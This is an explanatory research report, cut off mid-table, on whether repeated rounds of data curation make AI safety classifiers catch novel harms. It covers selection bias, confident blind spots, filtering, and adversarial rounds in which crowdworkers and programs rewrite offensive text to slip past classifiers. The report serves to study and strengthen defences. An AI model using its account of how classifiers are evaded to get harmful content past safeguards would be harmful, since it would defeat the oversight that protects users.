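# Does iterative curation of training data produce safety classifiers that generalise to novel harms?

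## What is iterative curation, and what would count as catching a novel harm?

A safety classifier is a model that scores text, and sometimes images, for harmfulness. Social media platforms use safety classifiers to moderate posts, and AI companies use them to check what people ask a chatbot and what it writes back. Developers collect examples, label each one as harmful or harmless, and train the model to reproduce the labels. The first collection is rarely good enough, so developers often use the trained classifier to select more texts worth labelling, or look for texts it gets wrong, and then train a new classifier on the new data. This practice is called iterative curation, and each cycle of collecting and retraining is a round.

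These rounds fix weaknesses that the developers have noticed or know how to look for. People also misuse AI systems in ways nobody has collected examples of, and it is an open question how well a classifier recognises those after many rounds.

### What a safety classifier takes in and puts out

OpenAI's moderation model, for example, is free for developers to use. According to OpenAI's developer guide, it takes a text or an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. It also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category and one for the input as a whole. A still from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. Developers can request scores for both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. Other classifiers read the message and the reply together, which helps when an innocent-looking reply is harmful only as an answer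 to the question before it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on the defences around Anthropic's Claude models, compares the two designs.

Many recent classifiers are large language models, usually called guard models. They read a written policy along with the text and answer "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) gets a score from Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, by taking the probability that the model assigns to the first word of its answer.

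Training usually starts from a language model already trained on a large body of ordinary text. The developers run a labelled example through the model and adjust its parameters slightly to move its score towards the label. They repeat this over the whole training set. *Opir* (2026) puts the public dataset WildGuardMix at 92,000 labelled examples in 13 risk categories, and the multilingual PolyGuardMix at 1.91 million. The Qwen Team at Alibaba used more than 1.19 million for its guard model, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). People labelled some of these examples, and the team labelled others by combining votes from several of its language models.

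A model trained in this way learns any patterns that distinguish the examples labelled harmful from those labelled harmless, even if those patterns have nothing to do with harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier OpenAI moderation system that could classify the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hate speech, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful.

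### Thresholds and measures

To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which an input counts as harmful. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless text. The table below uses invented figures for a classifier that screens 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The last column shows the results for a classifier that flags nothing.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 | Nothing flagged |
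|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 80 | 95 | 0 |
| Harmful, passed | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless, flagged | 99 | 495 | 0 |
| Harmless, passed | 9,801 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 5% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Recall | 80% | 95% | 0% |
| Precision | 45% | 16% | undefined |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 95.0% | 99.0% |

The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that the classifier passes as safe, and recall is the share that it catches, so the two add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, which is 80 out of 179 at a threshold of 0.5. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 15 more harmful messages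 but also flags 396 more harmless ones.

Accuracy, the share of all messages that a classifier gets right, is the most familiar measure but a poor one here. The classifier that flags nothing is right 99% of the time, which makes it more accurate than the other two. Harmful messages can be far rarer in real traffic than in this example. Of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.017% included hateful threats and 0.04% included self-harm, so a self-harm classifier that never flagged anything would have been 99.96% accurate on them.

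Rarity also sharply lowers precision. Suppose a classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate screens a million such prompts. It catches 320 of the 400 that involve self-harm and flags almost 10,000 that do not, so only about 3% of its flags are correct. Developers therefore also count refusals on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the forerunner of the system mentioned above, recalibrated the classifiers' thresholds and broadened their training data to reduce false alarms. The resulting classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai.

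Published F1 scores depend heavily on the classifier's threshold. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) found that one of their small classifiers had a recall of 89.5% but a precision of only 54.1% on the ToxicChat test set, for an F1 of about 67%. Adjusting the threshold, without retraining, raised the F1 to 75%. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats borderline cases as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. Its largest version scores 91.4 on the Aegis benchmark and 68.9 on ToxicChat in strict mode, compared with 76.0 and 82.8 in loose mode. An apparent gain from one round of curation to the next may therefore be partly due to a shifted threshold.

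The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over all levels of recall, so it does not require choosing a threshold. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists values from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment. Like every other measure here, AUPRC describes only the examples in the test set, so a classifier can miss every instance of a harm that is absent from the test set without lowering its score.

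### Two ways to run a round

One method of iterative curation is to use the current classifier to select new training data. Markov and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this. The team drew a large random sample of real traffic, masked personal information, and scored every text with the latest model. It then chose some texts for labelling at random, some from those that scored above a threshold for a category, and some from those that scored close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. Annotators labelled these texts, and the team added them to the training set and trained a new model, which scored the next sample. OpenAI's 2026 document describes a loop of the same general design for its current classifier.

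The old classifier can also help clean data that is already labelled. Markov and colleagues periodically split their training set in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They flagged the examples where scores and labels disagreed and audited a random sample of them. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, they had the whole flagged batch relabelled. The Qwen Team used a similar cross-check to find the borderline cases it labels "controversial".

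Selection by score is unlikely to pick out harmful text that the old classifier confidently scores as harmless. Only random sampling is likely to bring such text to an annotator, and it finds few examples. At the rate given above, 10,000 random prompts contain about four that involve self-harm, whether or not the classifier would have caught them. A blind spot is a region of harmful inputs that the classifier passes and the curation process rarely or never samples.

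The alternative is adversarial data collection, which starts from failures. Developers ask people or programs to produce inputs that the current classifier gets wrong. They check the correct label of each input, add the failures to the training data, train a successor, and have the same people or programs try to make it fail too. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, credit Dinan and colleagues with an early version from 2019 called "build it, break it, fix it". OpenAI's moderation team did something similar on a small scale through red-teaming (organised attempts to make a system fail). Its testers noticed that the model gave high hate scores to texts containing a hash sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The team then wrote and generated synthetic examples to correct such errors.

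This loop can find mistakes that the old classifier does not flag itself, but it is limited by the kinds of examples the searcher can come up with. Programs that rewrite toxic comments to get them past a classifier mostly produce new versions of old harms. When Lal and colleagues tested such programs, one established program succeeded with 35% to 49% of its rewrites, but no program managed more than about 5% that both succeeded and belonged to a "harm dimension" absent from the comments it started with.

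### Three grades of novelty

Whether a classifier "generalises to novel harms" depends on how novel the harm is, and it is useful to separate three grades.

*New wording* is the mildest kind of novelty, where the harm is known and only its expression or disguise is unfamiliar. OpenAI gives "how to shoplift" as an example of its category for illicit advice. If the training data contains that phrase, a request for tips on leaving a store without paying is new wording.

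A harm is a *new kind* if it belongs to a category the classifier was trained on, but its target or type was not in the training data. For example, OpenAI's scheme counts abuse aimed at a group such as chess players as harassment. If all the harassment in a training set is aimed at football fans and musicians, a post demanding that cafés turn chess players away is a new kind.

The strongest grade is *new category*, a harm of a kind that no training label covered. For example, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced two categories that the earlier moderation models lacked, both for advice on wrongdoing. For those earlier models, "how to shoplift" belonged to a new category because the phrase is not hateful, sexual or violent and is unrelated to self-harm.

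The shoplifting phrase can therefore be routine for one classifier and wholly novel for another, depending on the labelled examples each was trained on. We can't judge how novel an input is without knowing what those examples were. Even a phrase that is novel relative to the labels may cover a familiar subject, because the language model underneath the classifier was very probably trained on text about shoplifting. This prior knowledge is the main reason to hope that a classifier could recognise a harm that nobody labelled for it.

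In this report, a classifier catches a novel harm if it flags the input as harmful, whatever category it assigns, at a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable. Without the limit on false alarms, a classifier that flags everything would count as catching every novel harm. *ProGuard* (2025) uses a stricter test that also requires the model to recognise that a harm falls outside its list of categories. Most of the models tested struggled with this.

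### Why success at one grade does not imply success at the next

To handle new wording, a classifier has to recognise a familiar meaning in unfamiliar words. To handle a new kind of harm, it must also have learned which details do not matter, such as who the target is. To handle a new category, it needs some general notion of harm, because none of the specific lessons apply. A classifier can do well on its training set by learning only the narrow lesson. If every hateful example names one of five groups, the classifier can rely on the names, and this will keep working for any number of paraphrases about those groups.

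Classifiers can fail even at the mildest grade of novelty. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guard models on chatbot replies and paraphrases of them. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Among replies that a model had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of replies confidently rated safe had a paraphrase rated unsafe. Verdicts were therefore less stable for replies rated unsafe, where a changed verdict means a miss, although the round percentages for some models suggest that few replies fell into this group.

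A classifier can also fail when familiar words appear in a new combination. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, trained a model to mark threats in real posts, then tested it on synthetic posts that paired expressions from the training data evenly with a range of targets. Its score, a variant of F1, fell from 73.8 to 56.6. Most of its errors were threats it missed in new contexts. In one case, it recognised a threatening phrase in a post about one group but missed the same phrase in a post about another.

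*Checking HateCheck* (2022) gives the clearest comparison of how well a classifier generalises to cases at different distances from its training data. Luz de Araujo and Roth took a language model trained on labelled tweets and trained it further on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short test cases for hate speech detectors. The suite covers seven target groups and 29 functions, such as implicit derogation or the negation of a hateful statement, grouped into 11 classes. The researchers held out one group, one function or one whole class at a time. Further training raised accuracy most on held-out groups and less on held-out functions. On held-out classes, accuracy fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. The gain on held-out groups is less impressive than it sounds, because templates generated many of the cases and those for a held-out group often differed from the training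 data by a single word. The lack of improvement on held-out classes is more telling. Every case in the suite concerns hate speech, so even a held-out class is much less novel than a new category of harm.

Islam and Surdeanu obtained a more hopeful result with a newer model. They removed four risk topics from the training data, then tested the model on them. F1 hardly changed for violence, fraud and disinformation, but fell from 87.3 to 62.2 for copyright violations. However, the training data still included a separate topic for material harm caused by misinformation, so by the definitions above, the disinformation test looks more like a new kind than a new category. Copyright has no such obviously related topic.

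The grade a test measures therefore depends on what the test holds out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) distinguishes leaving out a whole dataset from leaving out a whole category of attack. A random split of a single dataset may involve no novelty. The following sections sort experiments into the three grades by what their training data lacked, even where their authors use a different label.

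## What does a classifier gain, and what does it miss, when its predecessor picks the training data?

In active learning, a model helps choose which examples people label next. The main advantage is that this saves annotators' time. Annotators who work through a random sample of ordinary traffic spend nearly all their time on harmless texts, whereas even a poor classifier can direct them to texts that are more likely to be harmful. But they never see the texts that the classifier scores too low to select, even when those texts are harmful.

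### What OpenAI gained from selection

Markov and colleagues measured what selection added to OpenAI's 2022 moderation system. They trained a first classifier on 6,000 labelled examples from public data and used it to score 500,000 texts from OpenAI's real traffic. They chose about 2,000 of these texts for labelling, added them to the training set and trained the next classifier. They did this three times with the strategy described earlier, which selects random, high-scoring and uncertain texts in parallel. They then compared the results with those of an otherwise identical procedure that chose every text at random.

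| Category | Share of randomly chosen texts | Share of selected texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |

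About 40% of the selected texts fell into at least one harmful category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The ratios for the rarest categories are rough because the random sample contained so few examples. Each procedure added about 6,000 texts in total, so the 0.03% rate of hateful threats in the random sample means about two texts, compared with about 40 in the selected sample. One more threat in the random sample would have lowered the ratio by about a third.

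Selection also improved the classifiers. After three rounds, AUPRC had risen more with selection than with random sampling in every category, and the team reports gains of up to tenfold for rare ones. The test set was about 5,500 texts from the same traffic. Unless the team enriched that set with harmful texts, it contained about five that involved self-harm and one or two hateful threats, too few to show how the classifier handles unusual varieties of either. The gains are good evidence about harms that were already fairly common in OpenAI's traffic, but little evidence about others.

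*TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) measured how many texts moderators would have to review to find 80% of the harmful ones in two public datasets, one of personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions and one of cyberbullying on the website ASKfm. Letting a model choose the texts cut that number by 20% to 55%. Where attacks were common, at 13% of comments, texts with the most uncertain scores made better training data than the highest-scoring texts, which were too much alike. For very rare categories the two strategies did about equally well, because even the highest scores were uncertain. However, a classifier can meet the 80% target while missing an entire kind of harm, as long as that kind makes up no more than a fifth of the harmful texts.

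Markov and colleagues included the random stream so that part of the training data would have the same mix as real traffic. The other two streams contain a much higher share of harmful and borderline texts, so a model trained only on them would get few examples of the ordinary text it has to pass. The random stream also matters for novel harms, because it is the only one likely to include text that the classifier confidently passes.

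### When selection helps an unseen harm, and when it starves it

Suppose a developer labels everything that the current classifier flags. Bayes' rule determines whether a particular harm, B, is more common in this flagged pool than in traffic as a whole:

share of B in the flagged pool ÷ share of B in traffic = P(flag | B) ÷ P(flag)

P(flag | B) is the share of harm B that the classifier flags, and P(flag) is the share of all traffic that it flags. Dividing the first by the second gives the enrichment ratio. If the classifier flags B more often than average traffic, the ratio is above 1 and selection helps, because annotators find more of B per label than they would in a random sample. If it flags B less often, the ratio is below 1 and the training set contains less of B than a random sample of the same size would.

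Suppose that, of a million inputs, 1,000 contain a known harm, A, and 100 contain a novel harm, B. The classifier flags 90% of the inputs containing A and 0.1% of harmless inputs. The table gives the expected contents of the flagged pool at two detection rates for B.

| | In traffic | Flagged, if the classifier catches 2% of B | Flagged, if it catches 0.05% of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known harm A | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
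| Novel harm B | 100 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Harmless | 998,900 | 999 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
| Enrichment ratio of A | | 473 | 474 |
| Enrichment ratio of B | | 10.5 | 0.26 |

For comparison, 2,000 randomly chosen inputs contain 0.2 examples of B on average. A classifier that catches 2% of B is nearly useless as a defence against it, but the inputs it flags include ten times as many examples of B as the random sample. If it catches 0.05%, they include a quarter as many as the random sample.

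The difference can grow over the rounds. Two labelled examples of B may be enough to raise the next classifier's catch rate a little. If the rate reached 10%, the next million inputs would yield ten examples, giving the following classifier more to learn from. At a catch rate of 0.05%, an example turns up only about once in 20 rounds, which is too rare to start this improvement. A random sample of 2,000 inputs each round would supply one about every five rounds.

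In this example, the turning point is a catch rate of 0.19%, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags. That is higher than the false alarm rate of 0.1% because nearly half the flags go to A. A classifier that can't distinguish B from harmless text would flag 0.1% of it, giving an enrichment ratio of about 0.5. For the ratio to fall much lower, the classifier would have to flag B less often than it flags harmless text. This could happen if it has learned to flag insults and slang. Ordinary conversation contains some of both and occasionally causes false alarms, whereas a harmful request in polite, technical language might contain neither.

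The same formula applies to the stream of uncertain texts, with "scores close to 0.5" in place of "flag". It also gives some idea of how the three grades of novelty should fare. New wording usually keeps some features of the harm as the classifier learned it, so its catch rate is likely to be above the turning point even when it is low. The same is often true of a new kind of harm, which shares features with the rest of its category. A new category may have no such features, and its catch rate then depends entirely on what the underlying language model learned in its earlier training. The developer can't check the ratio in advance, because estimating P(flag | B) requires examples of B.

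Even above the turning point, annotators spend far more time on A than on B. Traffic contains ten examples of A for each example of B, and the flagged pool contains 450 for each, even in the more favourable of the two cases. If annotators have time to label only 500 of the 1,901 flagged inputs, they can expect to label more than 230 examples of A, which the classifier already handles well, and on average about half an example of B.

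### What a filter leaves behind

Developers also use classifiers to remove harmful text from datasets, such as those used to train language models. In the case where the classifier catches 2% of B, removing everything it flags leaves 100 examples of A and 98 of B. Harm falls from 1 in 909 inputs to about 1 in 5,000, so the filter has worked well by any overall measure. But it has removed almost none of B, whose share of the remaining harm rises from 9% to about half.

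Improving the filter in the usual way makes the imbalance worse. If the next version catches 99% of A and still only 2% of B, then 10 examples of A and 98 of B remain, so B makes up about nine tenths of the remaining harmful examples. A spot check is also unlikely to expose this. A random sample of 2,000 inputs from the data left by the original filter contains 0.4 harmful examples on average. Most samples contain none, so the developer may reasonably conclude that the data is clean.

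Filtering of this kind may also weaken later safety classifiers. If an older classifier removed the harmful passages from a language model's training text, a safety classifier built on that model has less background knowledge to help it detect harms that are missing from its own labelled examples.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested whether filtering toxic text out of a model's training data makes the model worse at detecting toxicity. The researchers trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text filtered to different degrees by Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. They then trained every model further on the same labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, so that differences in the results came from the filtering. The harshest filter removed 39% of the documents and lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6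 on the fourth round of DynaHate, a hate speech dataset built from examples meant to fool classifiers. On Toxigen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about minority groups, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The labelled examples had made up for most of the loss on Toxigen, but much less of it on DynaHate.

Having less training text can't explain the result, because a filter for writing quality removed more than half the documents and still improved toxicity detection by about 2% on average. Longpre and colleagues also reversed the toxicity filter, removing the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, and got their best results on all four detection tests. Milder toxicity filters did little damage; one that removed 5% of documents lowered average detection performance by about 1%.

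In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an online forum with a great deal of abusive content, in steps up to 25% of the total. The models' ability to detect toxicity rose steadily with the share of toxic text. Li and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes separated toxic from harmless statements more accurately when the model had been trained on 4chan posts, but the average difference was only about one percentage point.

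Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on a much smaller model. A network that represents more features than it has internal dimensions must let some of them overlap. When they gave a tiny network few examples of certain sequences, its representations of those sequences overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as they added examples. If toxicity behaves the same way, a language model that has seen little of it will tend to represent it in a way that overlaps with unrelated features, which makes it harder for a classifier to pick out.

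In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, as a stand-in for dangerous technical knowledge. Probes on these models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as probes on unfiltered models, and the gap closed as the models grew. But the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models had learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is enough to recognise medicine as a whole. This does not help a model recognise toxicity, because toxic messages consist largely of words that the model has seen in harmless contexts.

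*Deep Ignorance* (2025), which removed text related to biological threats from training data, makes a similar distinction. It speculates that exposure to bad data helps suppress tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge, and that filtering works better for suppressing scientific knowledge.

The neurology result is more worrying for a safety classifier, which has to do more than recognise that a question concerns microbiology. It also has to separate a dangerous request from a student's homework on the same subject, and the filtered models did poorly on this kind of distinction within a field. Rathi and Radford saw a related problem when they trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering others. The model whose training text had lost whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. When they had removed only the medical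 words and phrases inside documents, the model learned the distinction well.

These experiments make it plausible that one generation of filters weakens the next generation of classifiers, but most of the measured losses were small, and the one large loss came from an extreme filter and a difficult test. None of the experiments filtered a language model's training text, built a guard model on that language model and then tested the guard model on a new category of harm.

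### When the old classifier's verdicts become labels

In OpenAI's loop, people labelled the texts that the classifier had selected, so a wrong score did not automatically become a wrong label. But labelling is expensive, and a developer may be tempted to have people check only the flagged inputs and accept the rest as harmless. This is the most damaging way to use an old classifier, because every harmful input it missed enters the new classifier's training data labelled as harmless.

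In the worked example, the old classifier passes 998,099 inputs. If all of them enter the new training set as harmless, 100 examples of A and 98 of B will be mislabelled. These similar numbers of errors have very different effects, because a successor that learns to recognise A or B as a group will follow the majority label for that group. Since 90% of the examples of A are labelled correctly, such a successor may catch even those its predecessor missed. But 98% of the examples of B are labelled harmless, so a successor that recognises B as a group will pass all of it, including the 2% its predecessor caught.

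Collecting more data does not help, because each additional million inputs has the same proportions. A more capable successor does not help either, because it may learn the error more exactly. Training on a predecessor's decisions therefore tends to amplify both what the predecessor mostly got right and what it mostly got wrong. The benchmark score can still rise, because the benchmark probably contains plenty of A and none of B.

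The evidence on how well classifiers recover from poor labels is mixed. Rathi and Radford report that classifiers judging single words or word fragments could learn to do better than the weak labels they were trained on, but classifiers judging whole documents could not. They studied medical text, but safety classifiers also mostly judge whole messages. Markov and colleagues asked a language model to write harmful and harmless examples, and labelled each according to what they had asked for. Adding twice as many of these as they had human-labelled examples made their classifier worse. They suspect that label errors harmed training, since the model already had a large set of good labels.

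Common quality checks are poorly suited to finding such errors. In the cross-check described earlier, two models each score the half of the data they were not trained on, and the scores are compared with the labels. If both halves contain B labelled "harmless", both models learn to pass B, so the scores match the labels. Voting among several language models has the same weakness when the models miss the same harms.

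Markov and colleagues also audited their annotators. For each category, they drew 10 texts that annotators had labelled harmful and 10 that the classifier had scored above 0.5. This checks human labels efficiently when harm is rare, but the audit could not include harmful texts that both the annotator and the classifier had missed.

### Confident errors

The worked example takes the catch rate for B as given, and research on active learning explains how that rate can stay low through many rounds. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) cites the computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta, who described in 2011 how a learner can miss whole clusters of examples that happened to be absent from its first labelled set. The learner classifies these examples confidently, so it doesn't select them for labelling.

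Suppose all texts lie on a line, ordered by how aggressive their wording is. Most harmful texts are towards the aggressive end, but a small group of courteous scams is at the calm end. The first labelled sample contains none of these scams, so the classifier's boundary falls somewhere in the middle. In each round, the classifier selects texts near the boundary, where it is uncertain, and their labels move the boundary slightly. The scams are as far from the boundary as possible and receive the most confident "harmless" scores. A flexible classifier could learn to recognise them from a few labelled examples, but the selection rule never picks any. Adding randomly chosen labelled texts would bring the classifier closer to the best its design allows, but adding only texts near the boundary can leave it permanently worse.

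*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls such errors unknown unknowns, a term from *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost). An unknown unknown is an input that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling is good at finding known unknowns, which the model gets wrong with low confidence. In the 2016 paper's example, a classifier is trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn only colour and then confidently label a white dog as a cat. Requesting labels for the pictures with the least certain predictions will not bring up white dogs. *D-CALM* (2023) adds that the problem gets worse when developers request labels in large batches, as they have to in practice, because they choose each batch before the model can learn from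 any of it.

Silcock and Löwe tested whether modern language models avoid this trap. Because these models are trained on text about every religion, a classifier trained on hate speech against one might easily extend to the others. The test used 39,565 social media comments, with hate speech against religious groups making up 1.34% of the training portion. The starting set contained 50 hateful comments, all aimed at Muslims, and 50 comments from outside the target class. Over ten rounds, each selection strategy chose 1,000 more comments for labelling. The researchers then measured how much hate speech the final classifier caught against other religions, which counts here as a new kind of harm at the start of the loop. They ran a parallel test on news articles, where the rare class consisted of world news and sports and the starting set contained only world news. The table gives averages over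 25 runs.

| Strategy | Omitted news topic caught | Hate against omitted religions caught | Hate against Muslims caught | F1 on hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 56% | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 90% | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Core-Set | 90% | 16% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Discriminative active learning | 91% | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |

On news, uncertainty sampling filled the gap almost completely. Silcock and Löwe suggest that sports articles are easy to recognise once a few have labels, which fits the condition derived above. The first classifiers were uncertain enough about sports articles to select some, and each one selected made the next easier to find. On hate speech, uncertainty sampling did far worse than labelling randomly chosen comments.

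Silcock and Löwe attribute this to confident errors on the omitted religions, but that seems to be only part of the explanation. The uncertainty strategy's classifier caught just 10% of hate speech against Muslims, which the starting set did cover. Even when the starting set represented all the religions, the classifier caught only 5% of the hate speech overall. The strategy also selected about 27 hateful comments aimed at the omitted religions, over three times the eight or so that 1,000 random comments would contain, yet it still produced the worse classifier. One possible reason is that the rest of its training set consisted mostly of confusing borderline comments, from which a small model may learn little about ordinary cases. An enrichment ratio above 1 therefore does not guarantee that the next classifier will learn the harm.

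This would have been hard to see from the F1 scores. Random sampling and discriminative active learning differed by only 0.03, and neither scored significantly below the best strategy tested, which reached 0.18. Yet discriminative active learning caught three times as much hate speech against the omitted religions as random sampling did. The evidence is limited because the model was small by current standards, its precision stayed below 0.2 with every strategy, and the test set contained only 63 hateful comments about the omitted religions. A large guard model might start with a much higher catch rate. But the experiment shows that a language model's general knowledge is not always enough to correct for a biased selection loop.

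### Three remedies and their limits

The simplest protection is to assign a fixed share of each round's labels to randomly chosen inputs. Every harm then has some chance of reaching an annotator, even if the classifier confidently passes it. But if B appears in 1 in 10,000 inputs, a random slice of 500 labels will contain an example only about once in 20 rounds, and a developer would need about 30,000 random labels for a 95% chance of at least one. Random slices therefore work well for common harms that have been overlooked, but poorly for rare ones.

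Diversity sampling spreads the labels over different regions of the data so that fewer are wasted on near-duplicates. *D-CALM* converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar texts into clusters and selects informative examples from every cluster. If B forms its own cluster, it will receive some labels even when the classifier is confident that B is harmless. Markov and colleagues did not try diversity sampling, because it would have taken too much computation. To add variety to their selection, they instead grouped texts by metadata and weighted each group in proportion to the square root of its size, so a group with 100 times as many texts as another had only ten times the weight.

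Discriminative active learning, the most successful strategy in Silcock and Löwe's hate speech test, seeks diversity by training a second model to tell labelled from unlabelled texts. It then selects for labelling the texts that least resemble those already labelled, without using the safety classifier's predictions. Of the 101 hateful comments it selected, 94 targeted the omitted religions.

This strategy did worse than uncertainty sampling on the news task, where the classifier was already doing well. It found 83 articles from the rare class compared with 219, and its F1 was 0.63 compared with 0.73. Selecting texts far from the labelled set doesn't always help either. Core-Set also does this, yet on hate speech it did no better than random sampling, and Silcock and Löwe could not explain why. Most unfamiliar text is harmless, so a strategy that selects it can easily use up its labelling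 budget on odd but harmless examples.

Lakkaraju and colleagues combined clustering with feedback. Their method starts with the inputs that a model has confidently assigned to one class, which for a safety classifier would be "harmless". It groups inputs with similar features and scores, and a person supplies the true label for one input from each group. It then samples more often from groups where it has found errors, and occasionally from the others. On the cat and dog pictures, it concentrated on groups of white and brown dogs and sampled few white cats. The method found errors more efficiently than random sampling, uncertainty sampling and two methods that looked for inputs unlike the training data.

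The method assumes, as Lakkaraju and colleagues state, that errors cluster together and that the available features can distinguish the clusters. It would also be difficult to use in moderation. In their experiments, the method could request labels for 20% of the confidently classified inputs, which would be about 200,000 in the million-input example. Its early searches also need to find some errors to guide later ones. If fewer than 1 in 5,000 passed inputs are harmful, almost every query comes back "harmless", and a group that contains some B looks the same as a group that contains none.

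Importance weighting corrects the distortion that selection introduces. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford developed a version with mathematical guarantees in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*. As *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning* explains, the learner gives each input a probability of selection and weights each labelled example in inverse proportion to that probability. An input with a 1 in 500 chance of selection counts as 500 examples if it is chosen, and one that was certain to be chosen counts once. On average, the weighted training set has the same composition as the traffic, even though the labels concentrate on the more useful inputs.

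The correction works only if every input has some chance of being selected. A rule that labels nothing below a certain score gives B zero probability of being selected, and no weight can correct for that. Silcock and Löwe make the same point about statistical methods that correct measurements for a classifier's errors. Those methods also require every text to have a known, positive chance of being labelled.

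Weights don't produce examples that the sample lacks, either. In a random sample of 2,000 from the million inputs, each example has a weight of 500. About 82% of such samples contain no B. Most of the others contain one example, which is counted as 500 when there are only 100. The estimated number of B examples is therefore badly wrong in any given round, even though it is right on average, which is why Beygelzimer and colleagues had to control the variance to get their guarantees.

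All three remedies search only inputs already in the developer's traffic, so they cannot find a harm that has not yet appeared there. Attenberg and colleagues instead challenged people to find cases that a model gets wrong with high confidence, so the search does not depend on the model's scores. Lakkaraju and colleagues object that this leaves the search entirely to human ingenuity, with no guidance on where to look.

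## Does training on the inputs that fooled one version stop the next ones?

In adversarial data collection, people write new inputs to fool the classifier, so the data can include text that nobody has sent before. A successor trained on these inputs should catch them and similar ones, but it also has to catch the next attempts, which are not in its training data. Two studies, from 2019 and 2020, followed harm classifiers through several rounds of this process.

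### Three rounds against a classifier of offensive messages

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, wanted to detect chat messages that people would find unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a new online acquaintance. They built their original classifier, A0, by training BERT, a language model from Google, on about 115,000 labelled comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Crowdworkers then wrote messages they considered offensive and saw at once whether A0 flagged them. The team collected 1,000 messages that A0 passed and trained A1 on these together with the Wikipedia comments. In the second round, which was used to train A2, messages had to get past both A0 and A1. In the third, they had to get past both A0 and A2. The team then trained A3 on messages from all three rounds.

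The classifiers might improve over these rounds only because they have more chat messages to learn from. To check this, the team also asked crowdworkers for 3,000 offensive messages without asking them to fool a classifier, and trained classifiers S1, S2 and S3 on the first 1,000, the first 2,000 and all 3,000. The team put a tenth of the offensive messages from each collection into test sets and another tenth into validation sets. They added nine harmless chat messages for every offensive one.

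About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of the adversarial messages in round one and 1.2% in round three. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the ordinary messages and 9.8% of the adversarial messages from round three. In a hand-checked sample, the adversarial messages also relied more often on figurative language and knowledge of the world.

The workers' success rate is the most direct measure of whether each repair worked. In round one, 74% of the messages they submitted got past A0. In round two, 31% got past both A0 and A1, and in round three, 18% got past both A0 and A2. The drop came from the retrained classifiers, since A0 hardly ever caught a message they missed. Training on old failures therefore stopped many new attempts, but not all of them.

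### What the successors caught

The table shows F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the offensive class.

| Test messages | A0 | S3 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
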